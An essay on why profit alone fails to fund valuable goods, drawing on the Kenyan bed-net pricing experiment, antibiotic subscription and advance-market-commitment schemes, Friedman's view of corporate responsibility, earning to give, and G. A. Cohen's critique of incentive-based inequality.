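A seller who can't make a profit might still charge something, to recover part of the cost and to avoid wasting goods on people who won't use them. People argued for a long time about whether to charge for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. Supporters of charging thought a price would screen out people who didn't want a net and make buyers feel they ought to use theirs.

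Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested these ideas at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. They randomly assigned clinics to give pregnant women nets for free or to charge 15, 30 or 60 cents. Four clinics received no nets from the programme and served as a comparison. An unsubsidised net cost about $5 to $7, so even the highest price covered only about a tenth of that. A few weeks later, the researchers visited 226 of the women at home, unannounced, to see whether they were using their nets.

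The first two results in the table are approximations based on the published estimates. The last two come from a model of how nets prevent child deaths, using mid-range assumptions about how well a net protects its user and her neighbours.

| Price of a net | Women who took one | Women using one later | Child lives saved per 1,000 women | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 99% | 65% | 27 | $284 |
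| $0.15 | 92% | 46% | 16 | $421 |
| $0.30 | 82% | 45% | 19 | $325 |
| $0.60 | 39% | 15% | 8 | $339 |

Demand was about 60 percentage points lower when a net cost 60 cents than when it was free. The drop was just as steep among women who hadn't received a free net from somewhere else in the previous year, so it wasn't simply because over a third of the women had already been given one.

The researchers found no clear sign that women who paid for their nets were more likely to use them. So few women bought one at the top price that this comparison is imprecise, and charging may have raised usage among buyers somewhat. But that can't have made up for the smaller number of women who got nets. Even if every woman who paid 60 cents had slept under her net, only 39 per cent of the women at those clinics would have been using one, compared with 65 per cent where nets were free.

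Cohen and Dupas also tested whether paying for a net makes people value it more. On some days, after women had put their money on the counter, the researchers surprised them with a lottery for a discount, and some of the winners got their net free. These women had all been willing to pay the same price, so any later difference in use would have come from the payment itself. The researchers found no significant difference, though this sample was small too.

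The price also did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. Anaemia is a common sign of repeated malaria, and buyers were no more anaemic than other pregnant women in the area. The women who paid 60 cents were more likely to be able to read Swahili and had spent more on getting to the clinic. This comparison included only 28 of them, but the price seems to have selected partly for wealth. Cohen and Dupas think many women wanted a net but could not save or borrow the money.

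Free nets saved the most children under all nine sets of assumptions in the model. Under four of them, though, charging 60 cents cost slightly less per life saved, because the programme bought far fewer nets. The experiment didn't include a profit-seeking seller, who would have had to charge about ten times the highest price tested and would probably have reached few of these women.

J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such experiments, says in its summary *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* that this and similar findings helped persuade policymakers to cut fees for preventive health products. More than 3 billion treated nets have now reached people around the world, according to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025). But in 2024 only 47 per cent of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under one, about the same as in 2015, and malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people worldwide.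 Three-quarters of those who died in Africa were children under five.

### Benefits that nobody can charge for

A net also protects the neighbours, because it kills mosquitoes and leaves fewer infected people for the surviving mosquitoes to bite. Cohen and Dupas cite a trial in which households within 300 metres of villages with nets benefited as much as households in those villages. A seller can charge the woman who takes the net home, but not the neighbours it protects.

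This is a reason to subsidise nets even for buyers who aren't poor. Let *k* be the value to other people of one more net hanging over a bed. In Cohen and Dupas's model, the right subsidy per net is *k* times the share of extra nets, those people take because of the subsidy, that end up over a bed. If half of them became fishing nets, the right subsidy would be half of *k*, because the subsidy is paid on every net but neighbours gain only from those in use. Comparing free nets with 60-cent ones, the researchers estimated that for each net fewer that women took, 0.95 fewer were in use. So the subsidy should be close to *k*, although the margin of error on that estimate runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.3.

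A seller can't charge anyone for a pure public good. Suppose a town needs a flood wall that costs 1 million. It would be worth 150 to each of 10,000 residents, or 1.5 million in total, so building it would leave the town 500,000 better off. A company offers to build the wall if residents pay 100 each. But the wall will keep everyone's house dry, whether or not they pay. A resident who refuses gets the wall for nothing if enough others pay, and if too few do, his 100 won't save the project. He gains by paying only in the unlikely case that the company is exactly one contribution short. If everybody reasons like this, nobody pays and the wall isn't built.

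The residents in this example are not poor, and they all want the wall. But the company cannot profit from it unless it owns the land behind the wall and can sell the plots for more once they are dry.

### Drugs that doctors should rarely use

New antibiotics are also hard to sell because patients take them for only a week or two, whereas a company with a blood-pressure pill can expect patients to take it every day for decades. Doctors should also save a new antibiotic for infections that older drugs can't cure, because each use gives bacteria another chance to become resistant. Suppose a company needs $100 million a year to recover its costs. It can charge $200 per patient if 500,000 people take its drug, but it has to charge $20,000 if doctors restrict the drug to 5,000. Hospitals are used to antibiotics that cost a few dollars.

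Selling more of the drug would make it profitable, but bacteria would also become resistant to it sooner. Most of the people who benefit from the drug never take it, so they don't pay for it, as with the flood wall. For example, anyone who has a hip replaced is safer if the hospital has a drug in reserve that still works, even if they never need it.

A company can face this problem even after its drug succeeds in the laboratory. Achaogen, a California firm, won US approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Many large companies have left the field for more lucrative drugs, according to CIDRAP's *Report highlights 'spots of progress' in a challenging landscape for new antibiotics*. Smaller firms now do much of the work and often struggle to pay for clinical trials.

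The number of candidate drugs is falling too. Large research companies had 35 per cent fewer antimicrobials in development in 2026 than in 2021, according to Gavi's *Few new antibiotics for children, report warns* (2026), although resistance contributes to more than four million deaths a year. Across all developers, the number of antibacterial products in clinical trials fell from 97 in 2023 to 90 in 2025, CIDRAP's *Reports identify weakness in global pipeline for new antibiotics, diagnostics* reports. WHO says few of these target the bacteria it considers most urgent. Low profits are a likely reason for companies to leave a field where the need is growing, though they can't explain the whole decline, because some candidates always fail for scientific reasons.

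### Future people and animals

Careful use of antibiotics also helps people who don't exist yet. Schweitzer and Rohde, in *WHO reports on antibacterial agents, diagnostics and AMR surveillance*, argue for action to keep these drugs effective for future generations. Patients in 2090 would presumably pay today's doctors a lot to prescribe antibiotics sparingly, but they have no way to do so.

Markets serve future people to some extent. A landowner of 70 may plant oaks that nobody will fell for a century, because she can sell the young woodland to a buyer who expects to sell it on. This works only for things that people can own and sell. Nobody can own the future effectiveness of penicillin, for example, so preserving it brings no profit. Even when people can own something, its distant benefits add little to its price today. If investors can earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, they will pay less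 than $8 now for something that will be worth $1,000 in a hundred years.

Animals can't pay either, and never will. A farmer may profit from giving his hens more room if shoppers will pay extra for the eggs, but then he is responding to how much the shoppers care. If a larger cage adds 3 cents to the cost of an egg and shoppers will pay only 1 cent more, a farmer seeking profit won't provide it, however much the hens suffer. A wild bird with a broken wing produces nothing that people can sell, so anyone who helps it must do so without profit.

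### The argument from unmet need

These cases support an argument against relying on profit alone:

1. If people did good only when it brought them a profit, nobody would do the good acts that bring none.
2. Some of those acts are among the most valuable that anyone can do.
3. We have strong reason to want the most valuable good acts done.
4. So we have strong reason to want people to do good from other motives as well.

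The first premise is true almost by definition, but people can still do unprofitable good for money as long as somebody else covers the loss. The chemists who worked on acoziborole presumably drew salaries, and Sanofi is a company with shareholders. So the argument shows only that someone must have another motive, possibly a donor or a voter rather than the person who does the work.

The other motive doesn't have to be kindness, either. The residents of the town could all vote out of self-interest to tax themselves 100 each for the wall, because each of them would end up 50 better off. But whoever gives the dying patient with $2 the other $8 she needs usually gets nothing back. She needs somebody who cares about the outcome or at least thinks it a duty to help, and so do the hens and the patient in 2090.

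There is good evidence for the second premise. Under moderate assumptions, free nets saved a child's life for $284. Cohen and Dupas warn that such figures rest on coarse assumptions, but even at ten times the price it would be hard to find a better use for the money. The claimed returns on research are larger. TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) cites an estimate that research on neglected diseases returns more than $400 for every dollar spent. TB Alliance develops tuberculosis drugs and wants more funding, so this estimate deserves more suspicion than the one for nets.

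The conclusion counts against the claim that a person who earns an honest living has no reason to do anything else for others. Few defenders of business would deny this conclusion, and it gives no reason to think less of a baker who works for profit.

### Waiting for growth

A defender of profit may reply that poor people don't stay poor, because businesses create jobs and incomes rise. In time, the patient with $2 will have $10, and the seller will want to sell to her.

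The history of malaria gives this reply some support. In Africa, deaths from the disease fell from about 140 per 100,000 people at risk in 2000 to about 52 in 2024. WHO partly credits better housing, nutrition and education, which tend to come with growth. Countries with malaria also supplied 44 per cent of the money for fighting it in 2024, compared with 33 per cent over the whole period since 2010. But donors were handing out nets and medicines in the same years, so we can't tell from these figures how much growth would have achieved by itself.

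Growth is also slow. If the patient's income rises by 5 per cent a year, which is a very good rate, it will take 33 years to go from $2 to $10, and she needs the dose now. Giving her the medicine need not slow growth and may speed it up. Cohen and Dupas cite an estimate that, in a place free of malaria, the gains from better schooling alone would more than repay the cost of a net.

The reply is weakest where poverty was never the cause. Antibiotic companies fail even in the United States, where patients and insurers are among the richest in the world. A richer town can afford its flood wall more easily, but each resident still does better if the others pay. Growth may benefit future people by making them wealthier, but it won't restore a drug that no longer works. It helps hens only if richer shoppers also become more willing to pay for the hens' comfort.

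### Gaps that charities leave

Another reply, which is correct, is that unpaid goodwill has a poor record too. Malaria programmes received $3.9 billion in 2024, 42 per cent of the $9.3 billion that WHO's strategy calls for. Research on neglected diseases received $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million less than at its 2018 peak, according to Impact Global Health. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* reports a further fall of nearly $97 million in 2024. Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, although governments had agreed on a target of $5 billion a year.

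Things have since got worse. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) describes "abrupt and far-reaching cuts" in international health funding during 2025. Anderson reports that DNDi spent 23 per cent less on research that year. At a meeting in Berlin in 2026, a senior German official called the non-profit drug partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned that funders could no longer promise to keep them going.

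Relying on donors also means depending on what a few of them care about. The Gates Foundation gave 83 per cent of the philanthropic money for neglected-disease research in 2023, and in 2024 it cut its grants to the partnerships by nearly a quarter. A partnership may have to drop a drug because one foundation has changed its priorities, whereas a company with a million customers can lose any one of them without much trouble.

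The argument from unmet need is that profit is not enough. Charities also fall short, but that doesn't make it profitable to treat the patient with $2. Suppose a thousand people need the $10 dose and can pay $2 each. A seller who cares only about profit treats none of them. A charity with $800 can cover the $8 loss on each of a hundred doses, leaving 900 patients untreated.

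## Paying for good that the market does not pay for

A charity with $800 can offer a drug seller $9 for every dose he sells to a poor patient at $2. He then receives $11 for medicine that costs him $10 to make, so he has a reason to look for poor patients whether or not he cares about them. If the charity bought the doses for $10 and sold them for $2 itself, its $800 would cover 100 doses. Through the seller it covers only 88, because the charity also has to pay for his profit. The arrangement is worth doing only if he is better than the charity at getting medicine to people.

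An offer like this is a pull incentive, a payment promised in advance for a result and made only if somebody delivers it. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. A subsidy per dose may be enough when the medicine already exists. When it doesn't, or when doctors ought to use it sparingly, funders have other options:

- A prize rewards an invention. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison built a clock that was accurate enough, but he spent years arguing with the officials who judged it, and was 80 when he received the last large payment.
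- In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a future product when poor countries buy it. An inventor can win a prize for something nobody wants, but this money depends on sales.
- A subscription is a fixed yearly fee for access to a drug, however much of it doctors use.

### How large the reward has to be

A company is considering developing a vaccine. The research would cost $400 million and has a one-in-four chance of success. If it succeeds, the company will receive a reward *R* on top of what it costs to make the doses, and if it fails, nothing. On average the company receives *R*/4, so it breaks even only if *R* is at least $1.6 billion. Spread over 400 million doses, that is $4 a dose above the cost of production.

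A company that tried four research projects at $400 million each would spend $1.6 billion and could expect only one success. Paying $1.6 billion for that success would therefore only cover the company's spending, though it may look like a scandalous profit on $400 million of research.

The real figure is usually higher. Each row below the first changes one thing about the example.

| What the company expects | Smallest reward worth trying for |
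|---|---|
| A one-in-four chance of success, with payment at once | $1.6 billion |
| A rival with the same chance, and a coin toss if both succeed | $1.83 billion |
| A one-in-five risk that the funder breaks its promise | $2.0 billion |
| A one-in-ten chance of success | $4.0 billion |
| Payment ten years after the spending, when investors want 10 per cent a year | $4.15 billion |

Pull incentives are no cheaper than grants on average. If one project in four succeeds, grants of $400 million per project also cost the funder $1.6 billion per success. The main advantage of pull incentives is that they draw on the company's knowledge of its own chances, which is usually better than the funder's. A company with a one-in-ten chance would accept a grant, but it wouldn't risk $400 million of its own for a reward of $1.6 billion. But only companies that can raise $400 million can compete. *Advance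 Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes pull funding as a supplement to grants, not a replacement.

The promise also has to be binding. Once the company has a vaccine that costs $2 a dose to make, a government can offer $2.50 and the company will be better off accepting, because it has already spent the research money. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A company that expects this won't start the research, even if every government wants the vaccine.

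### A promise to buy vaccines

The best-known advance market commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, WHO estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the scheme that same year. Kremer, Levin and Snyder were among the economists who helped design it, so they know it well but are not neutral.

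Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. The countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year. Each company secured a share of the $1.5 billion fund equal to the share of those doses it promised to supply, and received the money as an extra payment on its early sales. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which secured each of them 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million.

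The designers tied the money to capacity because, if the fund had just added a few dollars to every dose, a company with no rivals could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, only more slowly. Meanwhile, most of the children would have gone without.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine and receiving enough each year for more than 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues report that the vaccine has reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the programme's initial prices, it cost $83 to save one disability-adjusted life year, a measure that counts both early death and years of illness.

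It is much harder to say how much of this the promise caused. Vaccines for the strains found in poor countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge, so the companies had done most of the inventing. A 2021 evaluation by the consulting firm Dalberg found no evidence that the scheme had sped up the creation of new vaccines, though the scheme did lead manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials.

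Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi, the organisation that ran the commitment, helped the same countries buy the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period, but without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in these countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If pneumococcal coverage had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have been vaccinated and over 12 million disability-adjusted life years would have been lost.

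This suggests that the promise got factories built sooner, but the comparison covers only two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways. *Unjournal Evals*, a post about outside reviews of the paper, calls checking the robustness of the paper's estimates an obvious next step. If the commitment caused the whole difference, the $1.5 billion bought life years at about $125 each, not counting the rest of the price of the extra doses. If it caused only a tenth, each life year cost about $1,250, a much less obvious bargain. Kremer and colleagues, however, think that even a small chance of faster adoption would have justified the scheme.

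Activists complained that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the price should be compared with the lowest the companies would have accepted. Donors don't know that figure, and offering too little may leave children without a vaccine, which is far worse than overpaying. On one set of assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent chance that the companies would refuse the lower price. However, both companies stayed in the programme when the price later fell to $2.90, and Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of them would probably have accepted less from the start.

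### Antibiotics by subscription

Paying extra per dose would be the wrong way to reward a new antibiotic, because it would encourage overuse. A subscription pays the company the same amount whether doctors use the drug on 5,000 patients or 500,000, so the company has no reason to push for more prescriptions.

Britain has gone furthest with this. Under NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, experts score each drug for its value to the health service. A drug that earns at least half the available points qualifies for £5 million a year, and one that earns 80 per cent or more qualifies for £20 million, with two bands in between. Contracts last three years at first, and the health service can extend them up to 15 years in total. The company must guarantee supply, meet environmental standards in its factories, and stop paying sales staff according to how much of the drug they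 sell.

These fees cover only England, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own. At the top rate for 15 years, England would pay £300 million, well short of what a company would need if most of its projects fail. So other countries have to pay too. But much like the residents who want a flood wall, each country would do better if the rest paid, since a new antibiotic will exist for everybody once enough governments have made it worth developing.

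The health service began with a pilot covering two antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam. The annual fee was £10 million, and National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement* reports plans to raise it to as much as £20 million for treatments that offer especially good value. The pilot showed that a health service can run a subscription contract, but it couldn't show that subscriptions lead companies to develop new drugs, because both antibiotics already existed.

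The permanent scheme is running late. In August 2024, NHS England invited companies to bid for contracts due to start in April 2026. In June 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the contracts would probably be awarded in November and would start in the first quarter of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026). A government progress report published on 4 December 2026 still gave 2027 as the start date, according to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026).

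The United States has a bigger plan but has not adopted it. The PASTEUR Act would pay companies between $75 million and $300 million a year for each important new antibiotic or antifungal drug, according to AMR.Solutions' *PASTEUR v2.0 reintroduced in the US Congress* (2026). John Rex, who wrote the article, strongly supports the bill and works for a company that develops antifungal drugs. The scoring would resemble Britain's, but a drug could also earn points for being made in the United States.

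Senator Bennet's office (2026) puts the PASTEUR Act's investment at $6 billion, which would cover two drugs for ten years at the highest rate, or eight drugs at the lowest. Members of Congress first introduced the bill in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times, but CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that it had never reached a floor vote. The latest House version went to two committees in February 2026.

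### Who pays for the reward?

These schemes let people do unprofitable good for profit, which may seem to answer the argument from unmet need. If a large enough reward can make a company vaccinate the poorest children in the world, perhaps nobody has to care about them. The obvious reply is that somebody has to put up the reward:

1. Some acts help people or animals who can't pay enough for them, so these acts are profitable only if someone else funds a reward.
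2. A person who funds the reward loses money by it, unless someone else in turn rewards her.
3. This chain of funders has to end somewhere.
4. So somebody in the chain pays for a reason other than profit.

The argument is sound, but "a reason other than profit" can mean many things. A billionaire may fund a vaccine out of vanity, and taxpayers may pay only to avoid a fine. The argument leaves open whether anyone involved has to care about the children or think it a duty to help them.

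People can support public spending on some goods purely out of self-interest. Even selfish residents would want a tax to pay for a flood wall that protects their homes. Antibiotics may be similar, since almost anyone could need one. Senator Bennet's office cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that spending $63 billion a year on antibiotic research and access around the world would bring benefits of $1.7 trillion a year, or about $27 for each dollar. If that is even roughly right, a selfish taxpayer could support the spending.

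But a selfish person has hardly any reason to vote. Suppose the wall is worth 50 pounds more to a resident than the tax, and his vote has a one-in-10,000 chance of deciding whether the town builds it. His vote is then worth half a penny to him, too little to justify the trip to the polls. Most people who vote presumably think they ought to, enjoy it, or want to support their side. So even public goods that benefit everyone seem to rely on a little public spirit, though not necessarily concern about floods. The history of the PASTEUR Act also suggests that a large common benefit is not enough to get a law passed.

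Self-interest explains much less about the vaccine commitment. Norway was one of the five countries that paid, and Norwegian voters gained almost nothing from fewer cases of pneumonia in Malawi. Their politicians may have wanted to look generous, but that wins votes only if some voters admire generosity, and they would hardly admire it if nobody cared what happened to the children. Similarly, a company can improve its image by donating only if some people care about the good the donation does.

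They don't have to care very much, though, because taxes can turn weak concern into a large sum. Suppose a voter in a country with a million taxpayers would give up only one cent to save the life of a child she will never meet. If bed nets save a life for every $284 donated, her $10 would save about a thirtieth of a life on average, which she values at a small fraction of a cent, so she keeps her money. But a tax of $10 on everybody would raise $10 million and save about 35,000 lives. That is worth $350 to her, so she votes for it. Her choices are consistent because under the tax everyone else contributes too.

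Unprofitable good needs enough voters or donors who care a little and a government or charity that can combine their money. Everyone further down the chain, from the shareholders of GSK to the driver of the refrigerated van, can do their part for money. This seems to be the best answer to anyone who thinks such good requires a whole society of selfless people. It works less well for hens and for patients in 2090, because they have no vote and a voter who doesn't care about them at all won't support even a very small tax on their behalf.

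### Should companies earn and owners give?

If profit and concern can come from different people, perhaps they should. Milton Friedman argued for this in 1970, in a magazine article called *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*. His argument was about managers who spend a company's money on good causes:

1. Managers work for the company's owners.
2. The owners generally want as much money as the company can make within the law and ordinary ethical custom.
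3. A manager who gives up profit for a good cause is therefore spending other people's money on a cause she has chosen.
4. Owners who care about the cause can give to it themselves, and the others can spend their money as they like.
5. So managers should make money and leave the giving to the owners.

Friedman compared what the manager does to taxation, because she in effect decides how much the owners should pay and what the money should buy, though nobody elected her. He did not object to a sole owner giving up some of his own profit. He also thought that much of what companies call social responsibility is ordinary self-interest, as when a firm pays for a park to attract good workers.

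In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales disputed the fourth step. Owners can replace the company's good deed with their own only if it costs them no more, and preventing harm is often much cheaper than undoing it. A factory might save $1 million a year by dumping waste in a lake that would cost $5 million to clean. If it pays the $1 million to its shareholders and they donate all of it, they can clean only a fifth of the lake. Shareholders who care about the lake at all may therefore want the company to make less money.

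Friedman's argument still holds for other causes. A shareholder who loves opera can send a cheque to the opera house as easily as her company can, and if the company leaves the giving to shareholders, those who hate opera don't have to pay for it. But Hart and Zingales's reply applies to some gifts as well as to harms. In 1987 the drug company Merck began giving away a medicine for river blindness, a disease that affects very poor people. Once Merck had developed the pills, they cost little to make, and shareholders could not have made them on their own.

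Friedman might answer that governments should forbid the dumping, and then managers would only have to obey the law. That is the better solution where it works, but some governments are weak or corrupt, and some companies lobby against the rules that would bind them.

Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on whether a company should give up profit to do good, so that managers know what the owners want. This deals with Friedman's complaint about managers who impose their own taste. But it doesn't help a shareholder who loses the vote, and rich people get more votes than poor people because they own more shares.

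Even a vote may not protect the lake for long. Suppose the clean company is worth $100 a share, and a buyer who intends to dump the waste offers $101. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $100 by accepting, and her decision will almost certainly not determine who gets the company. If most shareholders think like this, they will sell to the polluter, even though most would have voted against pollution. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

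### Earning to give

A person can also apply Friedman's division to her own life by earning as much as she can and then giving much of it away. The philosopher William MacAskill popularised this idea, known as earning to give, through 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he helped found in 2011.

Suppose a graduate can work for a malaria charity for $40,000 a year, or work at a bank for $200,000 and give away $80,000. Her gift would pay for two people to work at the charity. If she took the charity job herself, she would probably displace another applicant who was nearly as good, so she would add only the difference between her work and theirs. She would displace someone at the bank too, but that person would probably have kept the money.

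The argument for earning to give is weakest where good staff are scarcer than money. A person may do more good by working at a charity than by donating to it if the next-best applicant is much worse, or if nobody else would have started the charity. MacAskill accepted this, and by 2015 he thought only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long run.

The job itself may also do harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A laboratory offers George a job developing them, and he knows that if he refuses, a keener man will take it. Williams thought it absurd to treat George's convictions as just one more item in the calculation. Hart and Zingales's reasoning also counts against some of these jobs. A man who sells cigarettes and gives half his commission to a cancer hospital may not give enough to treat the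 people he persuaded to smoke. Neither objection applies to most well-paid work, such as that of a dentist who gives away a third of her income.

The columnist David Brooks worried in 2013 that people who choose a career for its salary may gradually adopt the outlook of those around them. This is plausible, since a banker who planned at 22 to give away half her income may feel at 35 that she needs a larger house. But this seems more a reason to make a public pledge or start giving at once than a reason to avoid the bank, and people who work for charities can lose their ideals too.

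Critics of earning to give mention Sam Bankman-Fried most often. He went into trading to give money away, and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. His case illustrates a danger, though one case is little evidence of how often earning to give goes wrong, and most fraudsters have no charitable plans. Someone who believes that each extra dollar will save lives never has enough, and he has a noble-sounding excuse for taking other people's money. Ross's duty not to injure people rules this out, however good the cause.

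### Companies with two purposes

Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, promoted a strict version of the social business, in which the company must cover its costs and investors can get their original money back but no dividend. In 2006 Grameen and the French food company Danone set up such a business to sell cheap yoghurt with added vitamins to poor families in Bangladesh. When the price of milk jumped in 2008, the company raised its price and lost most of its sales in the villages. It recovered partly by selling smaller pots and partly by selling to better-off people in the cities. A company that must cover its costs will be drawn towards customers who can pay, even if nobody involved is greedy.

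Investors who want a return add to this pressure. Compartamos, a Mexican lender to poor women, began as a charity in 1990 and became a commercial bank. In 2007 its owners sold about 30 per cent of its shares to the public for more than $450 million. At the time, its borrowers were paying close to 100 per cent a year in interest and tax. Yunus was appalled and compared the bank to a moneylender. Its defenders said high profits had let it reach far more women than donations would have.

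The economists Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman later tested the effects of the loans. Compartamos agreed to expand into randomly chosen areas of northern Mexico, and the researchers surveyed more than 16,000 households in both those areas and the ones left out. They found some modest benefits and little sign of harm, but the loans did not transform people's lives. The high rates apparently didn't ruin borrowers on average, but a bank that still put its borrowers first might have used some of that profit to charge them less.

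In 2010, Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm studied several hundred microfinance organisations, which gives a better idea of what usually happens than one famous lender can. They used average loan size as a rough sign of how poor the borrowers were. Across the industry as a whole, the average loan had not grown, which counts against a general drift away from the poor. But lenders with rising profits tended to make larger loans.

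A benefit corporation is a profit-seeking company whose directors are legally required to consider workers, customers and the public as well as shareholders. Maryland created this form in 2010, and most other American states have followed. The requirement protects a manager who refuses to dump waste in the lake, but it does much less to stop a manager who wants to, because usually only the shareholders can sue, and they receive the extra $1 million.

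Etsy and Danone show the limits of a company's formal commitments to doing good. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified by the nonprofit B Lab for its treatment of workers and the environment. In 2017, after investors complained about its costs, the board replaced the chief executive and cut staff, and the company let the certification lapse instead of becoming a benefit corporation. At Danone, 99 per cent of shareholder votes in 2020 favoured writing social and environmental goals into the company's rules. Less than a year later, when investors were unhappy with the company's returns, the board removed the chief executive who had championed those goals. Danone kept the goals, however, and he may have lost his job partly because he managed the business badly.

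In both cases, the people who controlled the company could make money by changing its course. Changing who has control may therefore work better than changing the directors' duties. Neither case proves that investors always win, and reporters are more likely to write about a company that abandons its ideals than one that keeps them.

In 2022 the family that owned Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company, gave its voting shares to a trust set up to protect the company's values. The other shares, about 98 per cent of the total, went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on fighting climate change. The company can still try to make as much money as its values allow. A buyer who wanted to run it differently would need the trust's consent, and the trustees would gain nothing personally by selling.

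## Whether a just society would rely on the profit motive

A society can get a lot of good done by offering people money to do it. Even if every such offer worked, one could still object to a society that depends on them. Some critics worry about the power an offer gives to the person who makes it. Others blame the people who won't help without one, or think that an economy driven by such offers encourages everyone's worst traits.

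### When an offer is fair

Economists usually treat an incentive as a trade. Both sides agree to it, so presumably both gain. The political theorist Ruth Grant (2006), in *Ethics and Incentives*, treats it instead as a form of power, because it is a way of getting other people to do what one wants, like force or persuasion. For her, consent is only one of three things to check:

- whether the offer serves a legitimate purpose
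- whether the other person is free to refuse
- what the offer does to the character of the people involved

Grant doesn't think that persuasion is always better than bargaining, or bargaining always better than force. A Cato Institute review of her book contrasts a homeowner who legitimately drives out an intruder at gunpoint with a young man who illegitimately charms a rich widow out of her money. Grant also points out, in an interview with the CFA Institute, that swapping apples for oranges is a better kind of bargain than bribery or blackmail.

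Britain's subscription for antibiotics seems to pass all three tests. Its purpose is to have drugs that work when older ones fail, and a company can turn the money down and sell something else. Any effect the scheme has on people's character is probably good, since companies have to stop paying sales staff according to how much of the drug they sell.

A scheme in West Virginia is more doubtful. Times Higher Education's *Strings Attached*, another review of Grant's book, says that the state pays married couples on welfare an extra $100 a month to strengthen marriage. Stable homes may be good for children, so there is a case for the scheme's purpose. But $1,200 a year is a lot of money to a woman on welfare, and it gives her a reason to stay with a husband she ought to leave. It could also lead couples to see their marriage as a source of income.

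By paying the bonus only while the woman stays married, the state uses her poverty to influence a decision that most people make for themselves. Someone who judges incentives only by consent cannot object to this once she has signed the form. A defender could say that she is no worse off than she would be without the scheme, because she would lose only the bonus by leaving her husband. That is true if the state would otherwise have kept the money, but it could have given the money to poor families whether or not the parents were married.

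### What can the talented say to the poor?

The person who receives an offer may also have power. A surgeon who refuses a hospital post until the salary goes up is setting her own terms, and the patients may need her more than she needs them.

In March 1988 the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. G. A. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, examined a common argument for keeping the lower rate:

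1. Inequalities are justified when they make the worst-off people better off.
2. When the top rate is 40 per cent, talented people produce more than they would at 60 per cent, and the worst off are better off as a result.
3. So the government should not put the rate back up to 60 per cent.

The opening premise is close to what the philosopher John Rawls called the difference principle. Rawls thought that, since people don't deserve their talents, a talented person should earn more than others only if this helps those who have least. He thought extra pay could meet this condition by encouraging talented people to produce more.

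Cohen doesn't dispute the second premise, but he asks who makes it true. He compares the argument to one a kidnapper might make: children should be with their parents, this child will return only if the parents pay, and so the parents should pay. A friend of the family could decently say this, but it is outrageous when the kidnapper says it, because he is the one who won't return the child without payment.

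Suppose a consultant pays the top rate of tax on everything she earns, and all the tax goes to poor people. If the rate rises to 60 per cent, she will choose to work less.

| What happens | Earnings | She keeps | The poor receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| She works hard and the rate is 40 per cent | £200,000 | £120,000 | £80,000 |
| She works less and the rate is 60 per cent | £120,000 | £48,000 | £72,000 |
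| She works hard and the rate is 60 per cent | £200,000 | £80,000 | £120,000 |

If a high earner would cut her hours under a higher tax, the poor do better with the lower one. But they would do best if she accepted the higher tax and kept working, and she would still have £80,000. When she tells a poor man that low taxes are necessary for his sake, he can ask why she makes them necessary, and Cohen thinks she has no good answer.

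His argument has four steps:

1. Among people who owe one another justifications, an argument for a policy must still work when the people it describes put it forward themselves.
2. Talented people would work less at the higher rate because they would choose to.
3. They can't justify that choice to the worst off.
4. So the incentives argument can't justify inequality among people who owe one another justifications.

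Cohen sets aside cases where the talented can justify needing extra pay. An overworked surgeon might be miserable without the extra money, in which case it only compensates her for a hard life. Cohen also doesn't object to incentives for unpleasant jobs. If a banker is bluffing when he threatens to work less after a tax rise, the second premise of the incentives argument is false in his case.

Some people might be unable to work as hard for less pay. Cohen thinks that an executive who needs expensive holidays to recover from her job could still afford them at the higher tax rate. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler pointed out that some runners run their fastest only in competition, so some people might likewise need the prospect of money to work their hardest, however willing they were to do so without it. Cohen accepted that he had not ruled this out, but replied that runners mostly want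 to win or to run well, which suggests that people can also make great efforts without being paid for them.

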